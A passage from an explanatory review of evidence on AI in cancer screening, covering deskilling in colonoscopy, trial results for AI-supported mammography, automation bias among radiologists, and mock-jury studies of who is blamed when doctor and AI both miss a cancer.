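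Another difference is that the Polish researchers counted adenomas of any size, while the Norwegian trial excluded polyps smaller than 5 millimetres. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas per patient stayed almost the same. Both studies' results would make sense if AI made doctors worse mainly at finding very small growths, which are less likely to become dangerous. The Norwegian trial could also have missed a modest effect, especially among the less experienced doctors, some of whom did fewer than 30 colonoscopies after the AI was removed.

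A Japanese study is harder to reconcile with the Polish one, because the Japanese doctors also kept using AI on other patients. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al (2026)* reports that 53 doctors performed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years, some with AI and some without. In the colonoscopies without AI, doctors who started with high detection rates continued to improve, and the others showed no significant change. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, calls this reassuring, but notes that the study was done at a single centre and that the research team included developers of the software. Doctors may also have improved over the three years for reasons unrelated to AI, which could have hidden some harm from using it.

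*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy (2026)*, a letter to the journal, points out that in the Japanese data, doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the group without AI. It suggests that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths. That would be a serious failure, but the study didn't randomly assign patients. The researchers matched the two groups instead, which can't remove differences that nobody recorded. Invasive cancers are usually harder to overlook than small polyps, so some of the gap may be because more patients in the group without AI had cancer.

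Doctors who train with AI face a different risk. They might never learn to search well without it. The little evidence on this is encouraging. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies than doctors who had trained without it. But the study looked back at the records of only six doctors, so differences in talent or teaching could easily explain the result.

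It is also unclear how far any of this applies to radiologists. A doctor performing a colonoscopy has to move the camera and clean and expose the bowel wall as well as recognise growths, while a radiologist receives a finished image. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed research on AI and doctors' diagnostic performance and concluded that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or weakly designed ones, and doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm is. Testing radiologists in the same way would require measuring how many cancers they find without AI, both before they start using it and after months or years of daily use.

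## Do screening programmes that use AI find more cancers or fewer?

Breast screening programmes that use modern AI have mostly found more cancers with it than without it. In Taib's experiment, the share of AI-missed cancers that readers found fell from 71 to 39 percent, but a programme's total also includes the cancers the AI marks, which are usually far more numerous. An earlier generation of software did not raise the total, although it was expected to.

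### Computer-aided detection

Computer-aided detection (CAD) marks suspicious spots on a mammogram for the radiologist to consider. US hospitals adopted it widely, and insurers paid for it. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane recalls that studies of hundreds of thousands of women later failed to find the benefit people had assumed.

One of these studies, *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (2007), by Joshua Fenton and colleagues, examined the records of 222,135 women screened at 43 facilities in three states between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities began using CAD during that time.

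| | Before CAD | With CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |

The rise in sensitivity could easily be due to chance, but the fall in specificity was too large to be. That fall meant about 30 more false alarms for every 1,000 healthy women. Biopsies rose by about a fifth.

Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms both with and without computer-aided detection (CAD) in a later period, 2003 to 2009, when they may have been more used to the software. Constance Lehman and colleagues reported this in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (2015), which compared 495,818 mammograms read with CAD to 129,807 read without it, from 66 facilities. Sensitivity was 85.3 percent with CAD and 87.3 percent without it, and specificity was almost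 the same.

Some radiologists in Lehman's study had read mammograms both with and without computer-aided detection (CAD). Their odds of catching a cancer were about half as high with CAD. The estimate is imprecise enough that the true effect could be close to zero, but automation bias would produce a drop like this.

One likely reason for the disappointing results is that CAD marked far too much. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) cites a British study in which CAD made 1.59 false marks per exam. If five women in 1,000 have cancer, that rate produces more than 300 false marks for each woman with the disease. A radiologist who dismisses hundreds of marks in a row will probably dismiss some correct ones, as the baggage screeners did with explosives alarms. Radiologists who took an unmarked image as reassurance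 would also have missed cancers they used to find. Neither American study separated the cancers CAD marked from those it missed, so they can't show how much each problem contributed.

Modern AI makes far fewer false marks. The Google system that Warren and colleagues tested made 0.12 per exam in women without cancer.

### Counting the cancers that screening missed

A programme's detection rate is the number of cancers it finds per 1,000 women, so it doesn't count the cancers the programme misses. The rate can also rise without helping patients much, because some cancers grow so slowly that finding them two years earlier makes no difference, and a few would never have caused any harm.

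Interval cancers are a better measure of misses. They are usually found when a woman develops symptoms after a clear screening result, so they are recorded even if the radiologist and the AI both missed them. They also matter more to patients. According to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, they make up about 30 percent of cancers in screened women, tend to be aggressive and have a relatively poor prognosis.

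But many interval cancers are nobody's mistake, because some grow quickly after the screening and others don't show up on a mammogram. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked back at the screening images of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and could see signs of cancer in 31 percent. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, a review of 46 cases, radiologists classed 17 percent as plain misses and found nothing in 41 percent. The rest showed faint signs, which are easier to see when you know a cancer is there.

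This means a problem is slow to show up in the interval cancer rate. If a third of interval cancers are avoidable, and an AI makes radiologists miss a fifth more of these avoidable cancers, the overall rate will rise by only about 7 percent.

### The Swedish trial

The best evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading, in which two people read every mammogram. Double reading is normal in Europe, while in the United States usually only one person reads each mammogram.

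The AI scored each mammogram in its group from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The AI also helped radiologists detect suspicious areas. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90 percent of exams had a single reader and that the reading workload fell by 44.3 percent.

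A cancer that the AI scored too low therefore had one radiologist looking for it instead of two, and that radiologist could presumably see that the AI had rated the exam lower-risk. If radiologists had become much worse at catching cancers the AI missed, that should have done some harm in this trial.

The interval cancer results appeared in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The detection rates below come from a position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

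| | Standard double reading | AI-supported screening |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists found more cancers with AI, without raising more false alarms. In an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women, they found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it, though Sánchez notes that this difference was not yet statistically significant.

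Interval cancers were 12 percent less common in the AI group, but the uncertainty runs from a 35 percent fall to an 18 percent rise, so the trial didn't establish that AI reduces them. Its designers wanted to rule out a rise of 20 percent or more, and the trial narrowly did so. That is a good result given that the radiologists did little more than half the usual reading. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer that had reached stage T2 or beyond, which generally means larger than 2 centimetres (38 against 48).

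The rise in sensitivity is statistically stronger but partly reflects how researchers calculate it. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers, so every extra cancer found at screening raises it, even if that cancer would not have surfaced for years. If the interval cancer rate in the AI group had stayed at 1.76, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78 percent.

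Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, but, counting interval cancers, the AI group had nearly 8.0 per 1,000 and the standard group had 6.8. AI-supported screening found 1.4 more per 1,000 and prevented at most a few tenths of an interval cancer per 1,000. Chance may explain some of the remaining gap, but the rest is presumably cancers that hadn't yet been detected in the standard group. Many would be found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. The position paper gives the more hopeful interpretation, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and hadn't spread to the lymph nodes.

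### Germany, where radiologists chose when to use AI

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes PRAIM, a study of about 460,000 women at 12 German screening sites. Two radiologists read every mammogram, and each could choose for each exam whether to use a viewer that showed the AI's results.

The viewer tagged exams that looked very unlikely to show cancer as normal, and radiologists saw this tag in their list. For highly suspicious exams, it showed an alert only if the radiologist had read the images and called the exam clear. The alert, known in the study as the safety net, marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist had to accept or reject it.

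With AI, radiologists found an estimated 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and they called back slightly fewer women. The raw rates were 6.4 and 6.0. The researchers adjusted the rates because radiologists had used the AI viewer more often on exams that the AI classified as normal, which left the comparison group with a higher share of suspicious exams. The adjustment is reasonable, but it accounts for more than half of the estimated gain.

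More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that has not spread beyond the milk ducts and may never do so. The rise in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance. In MASAI, by contrast, sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in situ ones. The German paper has no interval cancer results, so it can't show whether the extra detections spared women a later diagnosis.

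In PRAIM, the AI ran on every mammogram, even when neither radiologist could see its output. The researchers could therefore count the cancers that the AI missed but people caught, which were those found in exams it had tagged as normal. Most programme results don't allow this count.

| Exams the AI tagged as normal | AI viewer used | AI viewer not used |
|---|---|---|
| Exams | 154,891 | 107,164 |
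| Women called back | 1,905 (1.2%) | 1,162 (1.1%) |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 100,000 exams | 13 | 23 |

Radiologists found these cancers a little over half as often when at least one of them was using the AI viewer. At the comparison group's rate, they would have found 36 instead of 20. Radiologists deferring to the normal tag could explain this gap, but with such small numbers, chance would produce one this large about one time in 20. Radiologists may also have been more likely to leave the AI viewer off for exams that worried them, which would have put more of these cancers in the comparison group.

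The number of women called back is some evidence that radiologists didn't simply defer to the AI. Those using the AI viewer were at least as willing to call back a woman whose exam the AI had tagged as normal. For most women in the AI group, only one of the two radiologists used the viewer, so the other had no tag to defer to.

Even if AI caused all 16 of the missing detections, the programme would still have found many more cancers with AI than without it. Radiologists diagnosed 204 cancers after accepting an alert from the safety net. The programme would have found some of these anyway, because the other radiologist had reported them, but the estimated overall gain was one cancer per 1,000 women, or about 260 cancers.

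### The NHS results

Three British studies published in March 2026 had less uniform results. One of them, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), tested Google's AI on old mammograms from 115,973 women at five NHS services. The AI detected 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, while the first human reader had detected 7.54. These figures compare the AI alone with one person, so they don't measure how much AI helps radiologists.

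Kelly and colleagues also simulated replacing the second reader with the AI. The human and the AI between them flagged 231 cancers that two human readers had missed, and missed 40 that the two had found. That would be a large net gain if every flagged woman had further tests. But in practice, other readers often make the final decision, in a step called arbitration.

Warren and colleagues tested that step by having 22 readers, working in pairs, arbitrate 8,732 cases drawn from the mammograms of 45,602 women at two London centres. One centre arbitrates only when the readers disagree, and the other arbitrates whenever anyone wants to call a woman back. The table shows the share of cancers that each arrangement caught.

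| | Two human readers | One human reader and the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before arbitration | 55.7% | 65.4% |
| After arbitration | 48.0% | 49.2% |

These percentages look low because they include cancers found only during the next 39 months, many of which were invisible at the time. Still, the advantage shrank from almost ten points to about one, a difference that could be due to chance. The remaining benefit was the saving in labour, which Warren and colleagues put at about 40 percent of reading time.

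The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who did have cancer. Most of these cancers were hard to see, and 80 were interval cancers or ones that screening found three years later. In 36 of the 84 cases where the researchers knew the tumour's location, the AI had marked the wrong place, so the arbitrators were right to find nothing there. They also often had earlier mammograms, which the AI did not analyse, and could take reassurance from a shadow that had not changed. They also dismissed 2,307 of the AI's false alarms.

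Reviewers lost most of the potential gain by rejecting correct AI marks, as Sossavi's radiologists sometimes did. None of this involved a reviewer failing to catch what the AI missed. The first human readers had done their work years earlier without AI, so it could not have made them less vigilant.

The third study used AI on current patients. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 trial covering 10,889 women in the Grampian region of Scotland. Two people read each mammogram as usual and made their decision, including any arbitration, before anyone saw the AI's result. If the AI flagged for recall a woman they had cleared, human readers looked again.

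The AI prompted 1,345 of these second looks, most of which took no more than 30 seconds. The readers called back 55 more women, and 11 of them had cancer. Routine reading had already found 106 cancers. Four of the 11 women had previously been sent to arbitration and cleared.

The AI could hardly have made readers miss anything here, because they did not see its output until they had finished. Readers might conceivably have relaxed because they knew the AI was there, though de Vries and colleagues suggest that taking part in a study may have made them more careful. Using the AI this way led to 11 percent more women being called back. The paper's main arrangement avoids that rise and reduces the workload, but those results are partly simulated. Interval cancer results will require three years of follow-up.

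### General radiologists in the United States

In July 2026, the journal Radiology published a study of more than 577,000 American mammograms. General radiologists, who read about 70 percent of screening mammograms in the country, found 3.76 cancers per 1,000 without AI and 4.99 with it. Hall (2026), in *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists*, reports that this brought them level with breast specialists using the same system, who found 4.76. The specialists showed no significant improvement with AI.

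Axente (2026) explains in *Study Shows AI Can Bring Specialist-Level Breast Cancer Detection to More Patients* that when a general radiologist cleared an exam the AI rated suspicious, the AI sent it to an expert for another look. The maker, DeepHealth, calls this a Safeguard Review. Some of the extra cancers were therefore found by the expert. This is a sensible use of scarce specialists, but it protects only against the radiologist's misses. If the AI does not flag a mammogram, no expert looks at it, and in a country where one person reads each exam, that person is the only check.

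The recall rate rose from 9.06 to 10.40 percent, which means about 11 more women were called back for each extra cancer found. The study compared results before and after the AI was introduced, so other changes could have contributed. Its lead author works for DeepHealth. The study has no figures for interval cancers or missed cancers because the data weren't available.

Other programmes report similar gains. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* gives a rise from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 in Denmark, with fewer false alarms. *Artificial intelligence–driven multimodal fusion for precision diagnosis and personalized management* gives a rise from 5.01 to 5.70 in a Korean study of 24,543 women. Here are the four main programmes side by side:

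| | Cancers found per 1,000 without AI | With AI | Interval cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden (MASAI) | 5.0 | 6.4 | 1.76 without AI, 1.55 with it |
| Germany (PRAIM) | 5.7 | 6.7 | Not reported |
| Scotland (Grampian) | 9.7 | 10.7 | Not yet known |
| US general radiologists | 3.76 | 4.99 | No data |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because the women's ages, the time between screenings and the number of readers all differ. But all four studies found more cancers with AI, so it seems to have done what CAD failed to do. It is much less certain that AI reduces the number of cancers that screening misses, because only one of the four has reported on that.

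### How a gain can hide a loss

A formula shows when a reader's gains on the cancers an AI marks outweigh losses on the ones it misses. Let *a* be the AI's sensitivity. Let *h1* be the share of the cancers marked by the AI that the reader reports, and *h0* the share of the cancers it misses that the reader reports. Then:

Team sensitivity = a × h1 + (1 − a) × h0

For a reader working without AI, h1 and h0 refer to the cancers that the AI would have marked or missed. The figures in this example are invented:

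| | Reader without AI | Reader with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate on cancers the AI marks (h1) | 79% | 92% |
| Hit rate on cancers the AI misses (h0) | 50% | 25% |
| Team sensitivity if the AI catches 85% of cancers | 75% | 82% |
| Team sensitivity if the AI catches 65% of cancers | 69% | 69% |

The reader now finds only half as many of the cancers that the AI misses, which is terrible for those patients. But if the AI catches 85 of every 100 cancers, the reader finds 11 more of those and only about four fewer of the other 15, so the programme reports a seven-point improvement. If the AI catches only 65, the reader finds about eight more of those and about nine fewer of the other 35, a net loss of about one.

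With these hit rates, readers find as many cancers with the AI as without it when the AI catches about 66 percent of them. In Taib's deliberately difficult test set, the AI caught 65 percent. So his experiment and the programme results needn't conflict, even if radiologists in the programmes defer to AI as much as his readers did.

An AI's sensitivity depends on which cancers are counted and on the threshold for recall. The Google system in Kelly's study caught 91 percent of the cancers that screening had found but only 54 percent of all those that emerged within 39 months. When Kelly and colleagues ran the system in the background at two London services, it flagged 11 to 12 percent of women for recall, more than twice as many as the first human readers did. They then set a stricter threshold, which usually lowers sensitivity somewhat. A programme that found more cancers with AI at one threshold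 could lose some of that gain at another, particularly if its radiologists had stopped looking carefully at unmarked images.

### What the totals leave out

The same formula shows why we can't tell from MASAI's result whether its radiologists caught the AI's misses. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that, on past mammograms, the version of the AI used in MASAI gave its top score of 10 to 87 percent of cancers found at screening and 45 percent of interval cancers. If the same was true of the women in MASAI's standard group, and any cancer scoring below 10 counts as an AI miss, the AI would have caught about 76 percent of their cancers. The two radiologists, working without the AI, would have found about 85 percent of the cancers it caught and 40 percent of those it missed.

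In the AI group, overall sensitivity was 80.5 percent. If the AI again caught 76 percent of cancers, the radiologists could have reached that total by finding 90 percent of the cancers it caught and half of those it missed, an improvement on both. Or they could have found every cancer the AI caught and fewer than 20 percent of the others, which would mean they missed over half of the cancers that the AI misses but double reading used to catch. This calculation is rough because it uses figures from a different set of women. But even with better figures for the AI, distinguishing between these two possibilities would require a separate count of how many of the AI's misses the radiologists found.

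Even a separate count would need careful interpretation in MASAI, because most exams in the AI group had one reader instead of two. If readers caught a smaller share of the cancers the AI missed, the cause could be deference to the AI or the lack of a second reader.

A programme's total also can't show whether a different arrangement would have found more cancers. MASAI compared screening with AI and, for most exams, one radiologist against screening with two radiologists and no AI. It had no group in which two radiologists read every mammogram and then saw the AI's output, as in Grampian, so its results can't show how many more cancers a second reader would have found. The case for sorting exams by risk depends partly on the cost of that extra reading.

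PRAIM leaves a similar question open because it tested two features together. Radiologists could see the normal tag from the start, but the safety net alerted them only after they had made a decision. If the tag led them to miss any of those 16 cancers, hiding it until after their first look might have prevented those misses while keeping the alerts that found so many others. But radiologists would probably have lost some of the time they saved on exams they expected to be clear.

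## Who is blamed for a miss, and does blame make reviewers more careful?

Courts have decided very few cases about medical AI, so most of the evidence on who is held responsible for a cancer that both the AI and the radiologist missed comes from mock juries. In these studies, members of the public read about an invented lawsuit and say which side should win.

### What mock jurors decide

The psychologist Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues published the best-known of these experiments in NEJM AI. More than 1,300 people judged a radiologist who had missed something on a scan, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that 652 of them read about a missed brain bleed and 682 about a missed cancer. Each person read one of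 five versions of the case. The table shows four of the brain bleed versions.

| What jurors read | Jurors siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and jurors learned its error rate | About 33% |
| The AI marked the bleed, but the radiologist reported none | 72.9% |

For the lung cancer, 78.7 percent of jurors sided with the patient when the AI had marked it.

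Jurors were much more likely to blame the radiologist for missing a bleed that the AI had caught than for missing one without AI. They were slightly less likely to do so when the AI missed it too, but only about 130 people read each version, so chance could easily explain the six-point gap. Half the jurors still blamed the radiologist in that case, so an AI's miss by itself does little to excuse the radiologist.

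The AI having missed the target too became a better excuse when jurors learned the AI's false omission rate, which is the share of the scans it clears that do contain a target. Bernstein thinks people assume that AI gets everything right, and that learning its error rate corrects this assumption. That explains why jurors who heard an error rate were also more lenient towards a radiologist who had overruled a correct alarm. Dismissing an alarm looks reasonable to jurors who know that most of the AI's alarms are false.

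It explains the shared miss less well. A low false omission rate means that the AI's all-clears are nearly always right. Jurors may have decided that the bleed must have been hard to see if such a good system missed it, or that the radiologist was entitled to rely on the system. If they decided the second, they were excusing the deference to AI that a reviewer is supposed to resist.

In a 2026 study in Nature Health, Bernstein and his colleagues changed how the radiologist worked. They reused the brain bleed case, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) explains that the scan was meant to rule out bleeding before stroke treatment. In that case, the AI flagged a bleed, the radiologist reported none, and the patient got a clot-dissolving drug that made the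 bleeding worse.

Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75 percent of jurors found the radiologist at fault when the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result. The figure was 53 percent when the radiologist had looked once without the AI and again with it. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, which appears to be an earlier version of the study, had 282 participants, so the 22-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

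The jurors were presumably rewarding effort, since a radiologist who looks twice and still reports no bleed has missed it twice. Bernstein told AJMC, in *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), that each practice will have to weigh the lower legal risk against the extra reading time. Practices should also consider whether patients benefit. In the Milan experiment on mammograms, reading the image first barely changed how often radiologists followed the AI's wrong advice, so a second reading could protect the radiologist in court more than it protects the patient. Because the AI caught the bleed in both versions, the juror study can't show how jurors would treat a radiologist who looked twice and missed a bleed that the AI also missed.

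### Do doctors judge each other the same way?

In many countries, juries don't decide malpractice cases. German courts usually rely on a medical expert whom the judge appoints. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, therefore tested 248 German doctors as well as 1,202 American and 1,358 German members of the public. They were repeating and extending an American experiment by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*

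Each participant read about a doctor who consulted an AI on a chemotherapy dose for ovarian cancer and then accepted or rejected its advice. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

| AI's advice | Dose the doctor gave | US public | German public | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
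| Standard dose | Standard | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose | Nonstandard | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Nonstandard dose | Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose | Standard | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

All three groups gave their lowest rating to the doctor who rejected standard advice from the AI. But that doctor had also departed from ordinary practice, so the low rating may not be due to the AI. The first and last rows show the AI's effect more clearly, because the doctor gave the standard dose in both. Both public samples thought this dose less reasonable when the AI had advised against it. German doctors also rated it lower in that case, but the difference could be due to chance.

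People seem to judge a doctor more harshly when an AI disagreed with the doctor, at least if the patient was harmed. The effect is small, well under half a point, and every average was above the middle of the scale. Choosing a dose is also quite different from searching an image, because a radiologist who misses a tumour hasn't considered the evidence and decided on another treatment.

### Mock juries and real courts

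None of these participants heard expert witnesses or deliberated with other jurors. The percentages count individual opinions, but a real jury has to reach a verdict together, so the 17-point gap could be larger or smaller between verdicts. Many real claims also settle before a jury hears them.

*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful death case that went to Alabama's Supreme Court over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The software's developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. This resembles the arrangement Doctorow describes. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, which covers the UK and Ireland, found in 2020 that courts had seemed reluctant to hold developers liable.

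But Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are now finding companies responsible for what their AI systems do. A single case about one licence is not enough to predict how the next court will rule.

### What the verdicts reward

A radiologist who cared only about avoiding lawsuits would have reason to order a follow-up scan every time the AI marks something. If they dismissed 100 alarms and one turned out to be a cancer, they would face the kind of case in which nearly four-fifths of mock jurors sided with the patient. Ordering 100 follow-up scans would avoid that case but give 99 people a scan they didn't need. The radiologist doesn't pay for those scans and is unlikely to be sued over them.

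This radiologist has much less reason to search carefully when the AI leaves a scan unmarked. In the earlier example of 100,000 chest scans, about 9 percent of marked scans contained a cancer, compared with 0.06 percent of unmarked ones. A marked scan is therefore around 160 times as likely to contain a cancer that could lead to a lawsuit if missed, even before accounting for jurors' behavior. If jurors are also a little more forgiving when the AI missed the cancer, the radiologist has even less reason to search unmarked scans carefully.

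Fear of blame could thus lead radiologists to order too many tests on marked scans and to search unmarked ones too little. The prevalence effect would push them toward both errors too. But the argument about blame is weaker for unmarked scans, because a radiologist who misses a cancer that the AI also missed still has a good chance of losing a lawsuit, and so has plenty of legal reason to search. If radiologists don't search, the cause is more likely to be habit, or that searching so rarely finds anything.

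The mock-jury figures also suggest when using an AI makes a radiologist more likely to be blamed for a missed bleed. The chance of blame was 73 percent if the AI had marked the bleed, 50 percent if it hadn't, and 56 percent if no AI was used. The average chance with an AI therefore passes 56 percent once the AI marks about a quarter of the bleeds that the radiologist misses, which a good AI could easily do. The radiologist should also miss fewer bleeds with the AI's help, so their total legal risk might still fall.

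Radiologists' actual behaviour gives mixed support to the idea that fear of lawsuits makes them more cautious. American general radiologists called back more women after they began using AI. Defensive medicine could explain the increase, but so could a rise in the number of alarms. The British readers in Taib's experiment called back fewer women whom the AI had wrongly marked, but they were reading a test set, so no patient could sue them. The London arbitrators dismissed thousands of alarms, but they were working on old cases.

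*Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of breast radiologists in which more than 52 percent named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress.

### Does accountability improve checking?

Blame might be worth its costs if it made people look harder. Psychologists have tested this mostly with students and simulated aircraft controls.

Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, found that people with an automated aid were more likely to miss events the aid failed to announce. Accountability would have to solve this problem. In the study, eighty students tracked a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half had an aid that announced events needing a response, but it failed to announce six of the 100. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six events, compared with 0.18 for students without it.

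The aid still raised the students' overall score, from about 84 correct responses to 89. Low trust in the aid evidently wasn't enough to keep them watching the gauges. They knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges never did, and they guessed that the aid announced only 81 percent of events, when the true figure was 94.

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick made some participants answerable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions, and these participants made fewer automation errors. Wilkins, in a thesis at Arizona State University, cites this experiment and one by Shah and Bliss (2017) as evidence that accountability improves performance. In Shah and Bliss's paper, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students did a visual search task that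 simulated identifying enemies in combat, with an aid that was right 60 or 80 percent of the time.

This is evidence that accountability makes people more careful, but the students had little else at stake, and in the flight task they could check the aid against gauges that were always right. Radiologists already answer to patients, colleagues and courts, and they have no such gauge for checking whether a faint shadow is a tumour.

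The results for professionals are less encouraging. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues told some of the experienced pilots in a flight simulation that they would have to account for their performance. This made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to say they feel accountable. A plausible reason for the null result is that pilots who fly passengers already feel as accountable as an experimenter could make them. Threatening radiologists with more blame might also make little difference.

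The effect of blame also depends on whom the reviewer has to satisfy. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, suggest that managers may rely on an algorithm if they expect the people they answer to will value its objectivity. This was a hypothesis about business decisions, but mock jurors do seem to value an AI's opinion. A radiologist who expects to face such a jury could protect themselves by agreeing with the AI, without examining the scan any more carefully.

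### Keeping or deleting the AI's opinion

Bernstein and colleagues came closest to testing this in a pilot study of chest X-rays, published in European Radiology in 2023. Six radiologists read the same 90 X-rays four times, once without AI and three times with results that supposedly came from an AI, and decided each time whether the patient needed a CT scan. The researchers deliberately made 12 of these results wrong, with eight false alarms and four misses. In one session, the radiologists believed that the hospital would keep the AI's results on file, and in another that it would delete them. The table compares how often they made the same mistake as the AI with how often they erred on those X-rays without it.

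| | X-rays on which the AI missed a finding | X-rays on which the AI raised a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% wrong | 51.4% wrong |
| AI result to be kept | 33.0% wrong | 86.0% wrong |
| AI result to be deleted | 26.7% wrong | 80.5% wrong |

The radiologists followed the wrong results less when they thought nobody would see those results later. Watts, an imaging manager who has founded an AI company, thinks a saved result leaves a record of the radiologist's disagreement with it that a lawyer could use. That fits the mock-jury findings, and if he's right, the prospect of blame made these radiologists perform slightly worse. But the researchers changed only what would happen to the file, so the radiologists might also have taken a saved result more seriously because it seemed official.

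The difference for false alarms was unlikely to be chance. The difference for AI misses was about as large but much less certain, because it rests on only four X-rays. Deleting the results removed only a small part of the harm. Without the AI, the radiologists had missed almost none of the findings that it missed. With it, they missed about a quarter of them even when they expected the results to be deleted, so worry about leaving a record can't explain most of the increase.

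Watts once had to write a policy for a group of 19 hospitals on whether to keep the marks that older detection software left on mammograms, and chose to delete them. A serious drawback is that deletion removes any evidence for the patient that the radiologist dismissed a tumour the AI had marked, and any record for the hospital that the AI missed one. According to *Radiologist burnout*, some institutions keep the marks permanently.

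### Who should be liable

*Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a review of the ethical and legal literature, says that established doctrine holds clinicians liable, though AI complicates this. Radiologists are divided. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41 percent expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for a harmful AI result, and 41 percent favoured sharing that responsibility with the manufacturer.

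In November 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest doctors' group in the United States, called for federal and state laws to protect doctors when an AI they used as intended harms a patient. Bettelheim reports that the AMA also wants AI companies to carry enough liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. The AMA thinks a hospital, insurer or vendor that requires doctors to use a particular AI should answer for the resulting errors.

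The AMA argues that doctors should not be expected to stand between the AI and the patient, because much of how companies build clinical AI and hospitals deploy it is outside doctors' control (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). Its framework also targets indemnification clauses, which are contract terms that make one party cover another's losses. A vendor can use them to pass its legal costs to a customer (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*).

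This is close to Davies's law that people can be accountable only for what they can change. It works well when an AI sorts patients by urgency without the doctor's knowledge, one of the dangers Bettelheim describes, but less well when a radiologist has the whole image on the screen. The AMA also wants AI to remain under doctors' oversight, and doctors who insist on the final say will find it hard to argue that they should never answer for it.

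The AMA's protection depends heavily on the words "as intended". If an AI's instructions tell the radiologist to read the entire image regardless of what the AI marks, a radiologist who skims an unmarked scan hasn't used the AI as intended. The protection might then not cover misses on unmarked scans, which are the most important kind. A vendor could write such instructions knowing that radiologists don't have time to follow them.

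Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor the AI's performance, because hospitals can't easily spot flaws in a system whose workings are hidden. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, is asking the FDA not to impose monitoring that adds burdens regardless of a product's actual risk. If both succeeded, some systems might go unmonitored.

Philosophers have argued about a similar case. In *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023) imagine a radiologist who suspects that a tumour is malignant, while an AI with a better record is highly confident that it's benign. The radiologist has disagreed with this AI before and been wrong, so he defers to it and orders no biopsy. The tumour is malignant, and the patient dies.

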